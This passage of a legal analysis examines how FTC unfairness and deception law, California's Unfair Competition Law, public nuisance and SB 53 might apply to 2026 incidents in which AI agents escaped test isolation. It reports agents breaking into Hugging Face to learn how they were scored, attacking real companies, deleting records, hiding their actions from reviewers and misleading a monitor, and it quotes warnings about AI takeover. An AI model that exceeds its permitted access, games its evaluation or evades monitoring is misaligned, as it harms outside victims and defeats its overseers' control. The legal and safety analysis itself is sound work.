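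*Neovi* still limits how far the reasoning of the Rytr dissents can go. Neovi was held liable even though its service had lawful uses, and the Ninth Circuit later repeated in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wells* that an unfair practice "does not require knowledge of consumer harm." Ferguson's test for deception requires that a company know or have "reason to know" of the misuse. That may not be very different in practice, since a company usually has reason to know of a predictable consequence. But the FTC's 2025 order does not mention *Neovi*, and an AI company sued in California could not safely assume that a court there would follow the order rather than *Neovi*.

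### What the current FTC counts as injury

Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described the agency's priorities in his *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (March 2026). He put "pocketbook issues" first, such as hidden rental fees and subscriptions that people never agreed to. He was more cautious about privacy, which he called "often a secondary characteristic" that may not affect what people buy.

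On AI, Mufarrige praised cases against companies that had lied about their products. According to the FTC's complaint against Workado, for example, the company had advertised its software as 98.3% accurate at detecting AI writing, although its own tests on non-academic text had found 53.2% accuracy. He cited the Rytr case as a mistake that the agency had corrected. He said it is wrong to condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner."

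Two weeks earlier, on February 26, the FTC had held a workshop on how to measure the injuries and benefits of companies' use of consumer data. Mufarrige recounted evidence from speakers that shoppers return fewer purchases when a website personalizes its offers, and that insurers may reduce accidents by monitoring driving. One speaker called for research into whether personalized prices could make consumers worse off.

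In his *Closing Remarks for the Federal Trade Commission’s Workshop on Injuries & Benefits* (2026), Mufarrige warned against speculating about a "parade of horribles" without "empirical evidence of harm." He said such speculation ignores the FTC's duty to weigh "the likelihood of substantial injury" against benefits. The opening speaker at a 2017 FTC workshop similarly contrasted "actual or likely" injury with "purely hypothetical" injury, according to the FTC's transcript (2017).

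This approach works well for harms that economists can study, such as hidden fees and data breaches, but less well for a harm that has never happened, because there are no past cases to measure. Asking for empirical evidence is reasonable if it can include tests, near misses and expert analysis. If the evidence had to be past injuries, the FTC could not act against a new danger until it had hurt someone.

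The agency does not seem to go that far. *FTC's "Measuring Consumer Injuries and Benefits" Workshop*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, notes that the FTC still brings unfairness cases over poor data security even when it can't precisely quantify the injury. In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they monitor the possible negative effects of AI chatbots on children. The orders are for a study and don't accuse the companies of anything, but the FTC could issue them without first proving that the chatbots were harmful.

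Critics want the agency to recognize more kinds of harm. In comments filed for the workshop, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and New America's Open Technology Institute asked it to take "a more comprehensive view" of how data practices hurt people.

### When the AI system itself does the harm

Much of the argument against the Rytr complaint concerns customers. Ferguson wanted the FTC to prove knowledge so that companies would not become lawbreakers because of "the subsequent acts of independent third parties." This makes sense for a tool that causes harm only when someone misuses it. It has little relevance when a developer runs an AI agent itself and the agent breaks into another company's computers, as in the events behind the FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The harm in such a case doesn't depend on a dishonest customer, so the comparison with pencils, which do nothing without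 a user, fails.

The finding on injury, by contrast, does not depend on who does the harm, so the FTC would still need facts showing that substantial injury to consumers was likely. These may be easier to find when the system belongs to the developer, which can test it and record what it does. Rytr could count the reviews its tool generated but could not necessarily see what happened to them afterward.

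In cases between these situations, a customer makes an innocent request and the AI system carries it out in a harmful way. For example, someone might ask an agent to find a cheap flight, and the agent might break into an airline's booking system to get one. Ferguson's knowledge test does not fit these cases because the customer has no bad intentions that the developer could have known about.

Like such a system, even Rytr's tool could produce something its user had not requested. The user who typed "dog shampoo" did not ask it to claim that a dog was shedding less. Holyoak answered that users decided whether to correct a draft and whether to post it. They would not have that opportunity with an agent that acts without asking them first.

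## The FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered other organizations' computer systems during tests. The FTC is investigating both companies but had not filed a complaint against either by early December. The agency can point to actual break-ins, which it could not do in D-Link and Rytr. It would still have to show that the break-ins hurt consumers or are likely to, or that a company misled people about safety.

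### The break-ins

The most detailed outside account of the Hugging Face attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another in a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

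METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts. The investigators studied how OpenAI's agents behaved, so the FTC would need other evidence of what Hugging Face and its users lost.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In a September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth, from January. In each case, the company had told a model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The results varied:

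- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into third parties' accounts but stopped once it recognized that they were real.
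- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

### The FTC's demands

The FTC confirmed its investigation on September 30, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). According to Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026), the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, so the disclosure cannot have been the original reason for it. The FTC is also investigating METR, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026), even though METR's report is some of the best public evidence about the attack.

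On October 14, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to both companies. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The incident records would help the FTC show injury, and the marketing materials would help it show deception.

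The agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company began pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that an agency spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

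Others have already sued OpenAI over the attack. A public interest law group filed its suit on September 29, and California filed one under state law in November.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had told lawmakers in April that the agency should not be an "all-purpose AI regulator" (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). He said it would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and fraud that relies on AI. Walker reports that he also accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors.

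The investigation does not contradict Ferguson's April statement, because the FTC would be applying an old law to particular companies. A case about false safety claims would fit the statement best. A case about how developers isolate their agents would come closer to general AI regulation, especially if the FTC sought an order as specific as the Eleventh Circuit required in LabMD.

The FTC has not filed a complaint, so nobody outside the agency can be sure what it would allege. Under Section 5, it might allege that the break-ins have already caused substantial injury, that further break-ins are likely to do so, or that the companies misled people about their safeguards.

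### Injury that has already happened

Under the first claim, the FTC would not have to argue about the word "likely." The companies also could not blame an outside criminal, as Wyndham did, because their own agents did the damage.

The Opus 4.7 incident may be the FTC's best evidence, since the model downloaded user data in bulk. The Commissioners held in LabMD that the exposure of medical data is an injury in itself, and Judge Winmill accepted a similar privacy theory against Kochava. But the Eleventh Circuit doubted in 2016 that Section 5(n) covers intangible harm. The FTC would also need to find out how many people the data described and how sensitive it was. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports another incident that seems much less serious on this measure, in which a model took control of a third party's system and viewed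 one person's personal data.

A developer would probably argue that the direct victims were businesses, while Section 5(n) requires injury to "consumers." Earlier cases weaken this argument. Corpay's customers were businesses, and the victims of the fraud in *Neovi* included Goldman Sachs. The victims do not have to be the company's own customers, since most of the people in Kochava's data had never heard of the company.

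The developer would have a better argument about the size of the injury. If each of the 15 systems that installed the malicious package cost $2,000 to clean up, for example, the total would be $30,000, compared with the $10.6 million that Wyndham's guests and their banks lost to fraud. The attack on Hugging Face may have cost far more to investigate and repair, but the FTC would have to prove that.

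Anthropic could also argue that the incidents were accidents rather than a business practice, and that an outside partner had built the faulty tests. But Section 5 forbids unfair "acts" as well as practices. The four incidents involved seven separate test runs, and Anthropic chose to run its models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

On costs and benefits, developers can fairly say that the public gains when they discover a model's dangerous abilities before releasing it. The FTC would not have to dispute this, because it could limit its objection to testing without reliable isolation. Anthropic's own assessment supports that objection, since the company wrote that the incidents would not have happened "had the environments been isolated from the internet as intended." If correcting the settings would have been enough, the fix would probably have cost little compared with the harm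 it would have prevented.

### Injury from further break-ins

If the injuries so far turn out to be small, the FTC could argue that worse ones are likely. It would have a developer's own measurements of how often its models do harmful things, which is evidence it lacked in D-Link and Rytr.

Anthropic built a simulated test in which the only solution was outside the task's limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time.

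These figures apply only once a model is in a badly designed test. To estimate the chance of a real break-in, the FTC would also need to know how often a developer's isolation fails. Suppose a model does something harmful in 30% of the badly designed tests in which isolation fails. If there is one such test a year, the chance of a harmful act that year is 30%. If there are ten, the chance of at least one harmful act is about 97%. Assuming that a harmful act usually injures consumers, the FTC could meet the "probable" reading in the second case but not the first. On the "significant risk" reading, it might win both.

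The 30% figure may also be too high for real systems. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world.

In its defense, Anthropic could point out that it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as serious beyond the four. But many of those transcripts had nothing to do with cybersecurity tests. An earlier scan had already found three of the four in about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet. The number of people hurt also matters more than the share of harmless runs, as it did in Kochava.

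The lack of other known incidents is better evidence of safety here than it was for D-Link, because an AI developer can read its models' transcripts, while D-Link could not see what happened in its customers' homes. But a search of those transcripts can still miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and METR found that OpenAI's agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

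Anthropic's strongest answer would be that it has changed how it tests its models. It says it has hardened its test environments, set requirements for outside partners, and added live monitors that reliably catch and block the behavior in these incidents. According to Almazora, it has also suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. If the new measures work, another break-in could be much less likely than one would expect from the company's record.

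The FTC could reply that isolation would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorized actions there. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors, which reviews transcripts afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in Anthropic's own tests, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

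Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that if AI companies did not slow down, an AI system could be able to seize control of the internet by directing large numbers of agents, perhaps in six months to a year, the Associated Press reported. The FTC might quote him too, but his warning is weak evidence of likely injury because it concerns what AI could do. Winmill dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Kochava because it relied on statements about what "could" happen.

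The simulated tests and the actual break-ins are much better evidence. The current Commissioners set aside the Rytr order partly because the complaint had too few facts to show likely injury, so they could bring this case without contradicting that decision.

### Deception about safeguards

A deception case would avoid most of these difficulties, because the FTC would not have to prove injury or intent to deceive. A misleading claim still has to be material, but the agency's 1983 policy statement on deception treats claims that significantly involve safety as material.

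If a developer advertises that it tests its agents only in sealed environments, while its staff know that the agents can often reach the internet, the advertisement is deceptive even if no agent ever attacks anyone. The FTC's request for marketing materials matters because it lets the agency compare what a company told customers with its internal records.

Anthropic has already changed its public account of its incidents once. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that Claude's reasoning had been biased toward that conclusion "despite considerable evidence to the contrary," and that the models had acted recklessly. The FTC could argue that the July account made the models seem safer than they were.

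Anthropic would have a good defense. It said in July that the post reflected its understanding at the time and would be updated. Anthropic itself then corrected the explanation, and it can argue that it published early so that people would learn about the incidents quickly. The FTC would also have to show that the difference between the two explanations mattered to customers. It might matter to a business deciding whether to let Claude work on its computers, but probably not to someone who uses Claude to plan a vacation.

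Punishing a company for correcting itself could also make others less willing to publish such findings. METR similarly worried that its own report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators. This risk is a reason for the FTC to choose its case carefully, but it would not excuse a company that knowingly made false claims.

The FTC might also examine Anthropic's statement that the behavior is "unlikely to arise in ordinary use." Anthropic presented this as a belief and disclosed the 30% figure for its newer models in the same assessment, so someone who read all of it would get a fairly frank picture. The claim would be easier to attack if Anthropic repeated it in advertisements without the unfavorable results.

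Developers can also point to their public warnings. Anthropic has told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That makes it hard to argue that the company hid the general danger. But few customers read securities filings, and a broad warning would not correct a specific false promise about how a company isolates or monitors its agents.

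State officials have already taken this approach to a different danger. On October 14, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

Deception is probably the FTC's easiest route, and Ferguson's April statement supports it. But deception law protects people who might rely on what a company says, and Hugging Face would have been attacked whether or not it had read OpenAI's marketing. A developer that promised nothing about its tests could endanger outsiders just as much, and the FTC would then have to rely on unfairness.

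### When the FTC can sue in court

Section 13(b) lets a federal court stop a company's conduct while the FTC brings a case in its own tribunal and, in "proper cases", issue a permanent injunction. The Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management* (2021) that Section 13(b) does not let the FTC recover money for victims.

The FTC can use this route only if a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The Third Circuit read these words narrowly in *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), a competition case. The FTC alleged that the drug maker ViroPharma had made dozens of filings with regulators and courts to delay generic versions of Vancocin, an antibiotic. Regulators approved the generics in 2012. The FTC did not sue until 2017, after Shire had bought ViroPharma and sold off the drug.

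The judges rejected the FTC's argument that it could sue over a past violation if a similar one was reasonably likely to happen again. They reasoned that courts use that test to decide whether to grant an injunction, but that the FTC cannot bring the case at all unless a violation is under way or about to begin. They did not specify how soon the violation must begin, but a chance that the company will do something similar someday is not enough.

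This rule concerns the timing of the violation. Section 5(n) concerns the injury, which may come much later or never. Under the Third Circuit's rule, the FTC's position would depend on what the developer is doing when the agency sues:

| What the developer is doing | Has a violation begun? | Has it hurt anyone? | Can the FTC sue in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has stopped its unsafe tests after a break-in | Yes, but it is over | Yes | No, unless another violation is about to begin |
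| It is still running unsafe tests, without a break-in so far | Yes, if injury is likely | No | Yes |
| It is about to release an unsafe model | No | No | Yes, if the release is likely to cause injury |

The FTC would therefore do better to challenge unsafe testing as a continuing practice than only the July attack. Developers will keep testing their agents, so the violation is continuing if their current safeguards are inadequate. The agency would need evidence about those safeguards, which its demands for documents and testimony could provide. It would also have to show that the tests are likely to injure consumers, because otherwise they are not unfair and there is no violation.

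To act against a planned release, the FTC would have to show that the release was imminent and that it was likely to cause substantial injury. In late September, OpenAI halted the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it did poorly on safety tests, according to Walker. That decision made it much harder to show that a release was imminent.

The FTC could avoid the Third Circuit's rule by suing elsewhere. Both companies are based in San Francisco, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has allowed cases over past conduct that is likely to recur. To end a case there, a developer would have to persuade the judge that it had stopped its unsafe tests and was unlikely to resume them.

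The FTC can also pursue past violations in its own tribunal. But a developer with customers in Texas could appeal the agency's order to the Fifth Circuit, which does not allow the FTC to try deceptive advertising claims in-house. The FTC may therefore prefer to bring a deception claim in federal court, where it would have to satisfy Section 13(b). Under the Third Circuit's reading of that section, it might be too late to sue over a misleading statement that the company had already corrected, such as Anthropic's July explanation.

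## California v. OpenAI: state law and threatened harm

On November 16, 2026, while the FTC was still gathering documents, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He relied on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's main consumer protection statute, and the state's law of public nuisance, which covers activities that endanger or disturb a whole community. Neither law contains the words "likely to cause." California also has a law about catastrophic AI risks, SB 53, but it reportedly did not even require OpenAI to report the attack.

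### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new security flaws and take destructive actions, yet tested them without the safeguards it builds into its public products. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

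OpenAI could answer that it did not foresee the particular flaw. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents got out through a previously unknown weakness in an internal service that fetched software for them. But a company measuring how well its models find unknown weaknesses should expect them to find one in the test environment.

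Some of the complaint concerns harm that has already happened. Hugging Face's security team worked full time for two weeks to repair the damage, Arntz reports in *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges* (2026). California says OpenAI's agents also attacked or broke into code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. The complaint's introduction does not identify any Californian who lost money or data. Florida's June lawsuit over ChatGPT, by contrast, cites a 16-year-old's suicide, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

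The state says more about possible future harm, arguing that any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control of its agents. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint mentions power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. The state also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term."

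Most of this is about what "could" happen, and a court dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Kochava over similar wording. The state's best evidence of future harm is OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were, since an agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that steals a company's passwords might both count. California complains that OpenAI has refused to provide details of all the incidents it knows about.

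Frequent failures can make harm probable even when each one is unlikely to hurt anybody. If each loss of control had a 2% chance of seriously harming outsiders, and OpenAI lost control another 80 times, the chance of at least one serious harm would be about 80%. If each loss of control had only a 0.1% chance, the figure would be about 8%.

Finally, California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Arntz reports the state's claim that OpenAI promised continuous monitoring but did not monitor its models' reasoning in real time in the environments where the trouble occurred. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, had called for continuous monitoring.

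The claim about misleading statements, like an FTC deception case, does not depend on any attack, while the nuisance claim depends much more on the break-ins and the risk of more. Threatened harm is the main reason to ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models, because no order can undo the July attack.

### OpenAI's response and the relief sought

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, Barmann reports. He said the company takes misalignment (AI behavior that its developers did not intend) seriously and would keep working with the Attorney General's office. OpenAI also says it has published technical reports, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*.

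The new safeguards could help OpenAI in court because they make another attack less likely. The point about other labs could hurt its case, because if every major developer knows that its agents may misbehave in this way, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The company had apparently not filed a formal answer by early December, but defendants in California usually have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint.

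California wants an injunction, abatement (removal) of the nuisance, disgorgement (giving up money gained from breaking the law) and civil penalties. Barmann writes that the state is also seeking damages, but the complaint's title does not mention them and the UCL does not provide for them.

Headwaters Wire puts the penalties at $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation. The total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counts as one violation, the two defendants could together owe at most $400,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took against Hugging Face counts, the maximum is $88 million.

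A judge could also count violations by the number of misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on the number of misleading communications. OpenAI could therefore owe more in penalties for its statements about safety than for the attack.

### Why the Unfair Competition Law may ask less than Section 5(n)

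The UCL forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice," and the state needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it violates almost any other law. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the Attorney General does not have to show that anyone relied on the deception or lost money because of it.

The state can also call a practice unfair without meeting a condition like the one in Section 5(n). California's legislature left "unfair" undefined, so the courts have had to decide how much injury matters and how probable it has to be.

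Bonta also doesn't need an injured client, because he sues on behalf of the people of California. But since voters tightened the UCL in 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they "lost money or property" because of the practice.

Four nonprofits may face this problem in a UCL lawsuit they filed on November 12 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes an AI model that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, and agents that tried to hack a university's digital library. Those incidents hurt other organizations, so the nonprofits will need to show a loss of their own.

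A 2023 California Supreme Court decision may help them. It let a medical association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had diverted staff time to respond to an Aetna policy. The US Supreme Court was less generous in *Clapper* toward people who had spent money to avoid a feared harm.

The UCL also lets a judge stop anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. If OpenAI announced a dangerous test for next month, Bonta could sue before the test began. But "proposes" refers to the practice, not the injury, much as "about to violate" does in Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, so he would still have to show that the planned test was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

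California appeals courts also generally refuse injunctions over past conduct unless the violations will probably recur. According to Headwaters Wire, the state notes that OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models ended on October 1, which helps show that the danger is continuing. OpenAI can reply that its tests are now safer. If a judge agreed, Bonta could still seek penalties for earlier conduct, so suing late would hurt his case less than it would hurt the FTC's in federal court.

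### The competing tests for "unfair"

In *Cel-Tech* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined "unfair" for lawsuits between competitors but left open what it means in consumer cases. The state's appeals courts have since used several tests in those cases. The state supreme court noted the disagreement in 2020 but did not resolve it.

Under the balancing test, the judge weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. This is similar to the cost-benefit analysis the Third Circuit described in Wyndham, so California could win a case over an unlikely harm if the potential loss were large enough. The FTC would lose the same case if the court read "likely" in Section 5(n) to mean "probable".

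Under some versions of this test, courts also consider whether a practice is immoral, unethical or unscrupulous. California courts borrowed that language from the FTC's approach of the 1960s, which the agency narrowed in 1980. In *Cel-Tech*, the California Supreme Court criticized such definitions as "too amorphous" to guide courts and businesses. OpenAI could fairly make the same criticism of a test that lets a judge weigh a speculative loss against the speculative benefits of safety research.

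Other courts require the practice to violate a public policy that is "tethered" to a specific constitutional, statutory or regulatory provision. Judge Tjoflat wanted something similar from the FTC in LabMD. Bonta might point to California's computer crime law, which forbids unauthorized access to other people's systems. But that law generally punishes people who act knowingly, and OpenAI did not tell its agents to break into Hugging Face. If a judge accepted the law as a tether anyway, Bonta might not have to estimate the chance of future injury.

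Under a third approach, courts borrow the federal test. In *Camacho v. Automobile Club of Southern California* (2006), an appeals court used it to reject an uninsured driver's complaint about an insurer's attempts to collect money after an accident.

The *Camacho* court stated the three conditions much as the FTC had in 1980, without the words "is likely to cause." A judge who followed *Camacho* might therefore look to the FTC's old footnote about a "significant risk," or might prefer the wording that Congress adopted in 1994. If the judge chose the 1994 wording, the dispute over "likely" would move to state court, and California law would require almost as much as Section 5(n) on this point.

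Bonta can avoid the choice among these tests by proving that OpenAI's practices were unlawful or fraudulent. He has most reason to rely on the word "unfair" if OpenAI broke no other law and its public statements were accurate.

### Public nuisance before anyone is hurt

Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything injurious to health or that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Arntz explains that California is applying this idea to people's ability to use their computer systems safely.

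Unlike a deception claim, a nuisance claim can protect outsiders who never relied on anything OpenAI said. It can also cover some dangers before they cause harm. The Restatement of Torts, the summary of American law that the Third Circuit used in Wyndham, gives storing explosives in the middle of a city as an example of a public nuisance. It says a plaintiff must show actual harm to recover damages, but for an injunction harm "need only be threatened."

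Courts have not agreed on how probable the threatened harm must be. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a toxic waste landfill next to the village of Wilsonville because the site was likely to contaminate the area. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but worried that the majority's standard was too strict. He thought a lower probability should be enough for an injunction when the possible harm is severe. His view is close to the "significant risk" reading of Section 5(n), but it was the view of one judge outside California.

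California's Supreme Court has been more cautious about feared harm. In 1996 it rejected a family's nuisance claim over electromagnetic fields from power lines, partly because the state's utilities regulator had found no good evidence that the fields were dangerous. The court thought a reasonable person who knew this would not be substantially afraid. Bonta is in a better position than the family was, because no expert agency has found OpenAI's tests safe and the company has admitted losing control of its agents many times.

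The leading modern case is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), in which ten California cities and counties sued over lead paint in old houses. A trial judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to find the paint and make the homes safe. The appeals court upheld their liability because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. It limited the fund to houses built before 1951 because there was not enough evidence that they had promoted the paint for indoor use after that. The companies later settled for $305 million.

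*ConAgra* helps Bonta because the judges treated abatement as a way of preventing future harm, not as a form of damages, and did not require proof of which company's paint was in which house. The fund could therefore pay for work in a home where no child had yet been poisoned.

But the judges knew that lead paint hurts people, because it had already poisoned many children. Their ruling is good authority for preventing more injuries of a known kind, such as further break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but weaker authority for acting against a harm that no AI agent has yet caused, such as a power grid failure.

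OpenAI also has more control over the danger than the paint companies in *ConAgra* did. They had sold their products decades earlier, while OpenAI runs its own tests and can change them at any time. That makes an order against OpenAI easier to justify. But the lead was still on the walls, while the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. An order could now abate only the way OpenAI tests its models, which is a nuisance only if it still endangers the public.

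OpenAI could also argue that it interfered with the private property of a handful of organizations, not with the rights of a community. California would likely reply that everyone with a networked computer is exposed to the next attack. That may be right, but it makes the nuisance claim depend even more on predicting future harm.

Critics have long warned against expanding public nuisance. A federal appeals court wrote in 1993 that a broad version would become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort." Rhode Island's Supreme Court rejected a lead paint case much like California's in 2008, and Oklahoma's reversed a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021. Both courts were reluctant to hold manufacturers responsible for products they no longer controlled.

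That objection is weaker when a company's own activity is the danger, as with a store of explosives. It is harder to say where liability would end. California objects in its complaint that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe AI experiments. If a judge followed *ConAgra* and made OpenAI pay for that protection, almost any organization that uses the internet could ask for money. An order to make the tests safer would raise fewer difficulties, although the judge would still need to decide what safe testing requires.

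### SB 53 and catastrophic risk

California's legislature wrote SB 53 specifically for advanced AI, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behavior by the model:

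- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally. Before releasing a new model, these companies must publish a report on it. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

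These duties apply before anyone is hurt, and the state does not have to show that a catastrophe is likely. "Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but the law sets no percentage. But SB 53 also requires much less than an injunction would. A developer has to explain how it will manage a catastrophic risk and then follow its plan, but the state does not approve the plan, which may be weak.

The duty to report incidents depends much more on actual harm. A developer must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, as KQED reports, but the notice does not have to be public. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack generally counts only if it causes catastrophic harm. If 20 people at Hugging Face spent two weeks on repairs and each cost the company $5,000 a week,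 the repairs cost $200,000, one five-thousandth of the $1 billion threshold.

One kind of reportable incident under SB 53 requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit such behavior, and KQED reports that it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

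That reading of the exception may be too broad. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether its agents would deceive the company. METR found that some agents had disguised their actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI arguably had to report this, but the state would have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he had worked to produce a bill that was "meaningful and impactful" and that Governor Gavin Newsom would sign. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and signed this one only after lawmakers softened it in response to industry pressure. That compromise weakened the reporting rules. Developers can usually avoid telling the state about escapes that hurt nobody, even though these are some of the best evidence of how likely a serious one is. Bonta's office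 learned of the 80 losses of control through its own investigation.

OpenAI might argue that the legislature considered incidents like this one and chose to regulate them lightly, so a judge should not use the UCL to demand more. *Cel-Tech* leaves some room for this argument, because a company is safe from a UCL claim if another law clearly permits its conduct or bars the lawsuit. But SB 53 does not permit unsafe testing just by not requiring a report about it.

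SB 53 could even strengthen the case against OpenAI, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it. If OpenAI's framework included the continuous monitoring that the company allegedly failed to carry out, that failure might be "unlawful" under the UCL, however small the chance of a catastrophe. The complaint's title page lists only the UCL and a nuisance statute, so it is unclear whether Bonta will make this argument.

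## How the tests treat an unlikely catastrophe

In most of the ten cases in the table below, someone had already suffered harm before anyone asked what might happen next.

| Case | Who decided | Harm already done | Evidence of probability | Size of the feared harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Harvester (1984) | FTC Commissioners | One death, eleven people burned | 40 years of accident records | Death or severe burns, one driver at a time | Unfair, but no order |
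| Wyndham (2015) | Third Circuit | $10.6 million in card fraud | Three break-ins | 619,000 card numbers | Claim went ahead, then settled |
| LabMD at the FTC (2016) | Commissioners, reversing the ALJ | A leaked file, no known identity theft | File open to millions of users for 11 months | Identity theft and lost privacy for 9,300 patients | Unfair |
| LabMD on appeal (2018) | Eleventh Circuit | The same leak | Not decided | The same | Order struck down as too vague |
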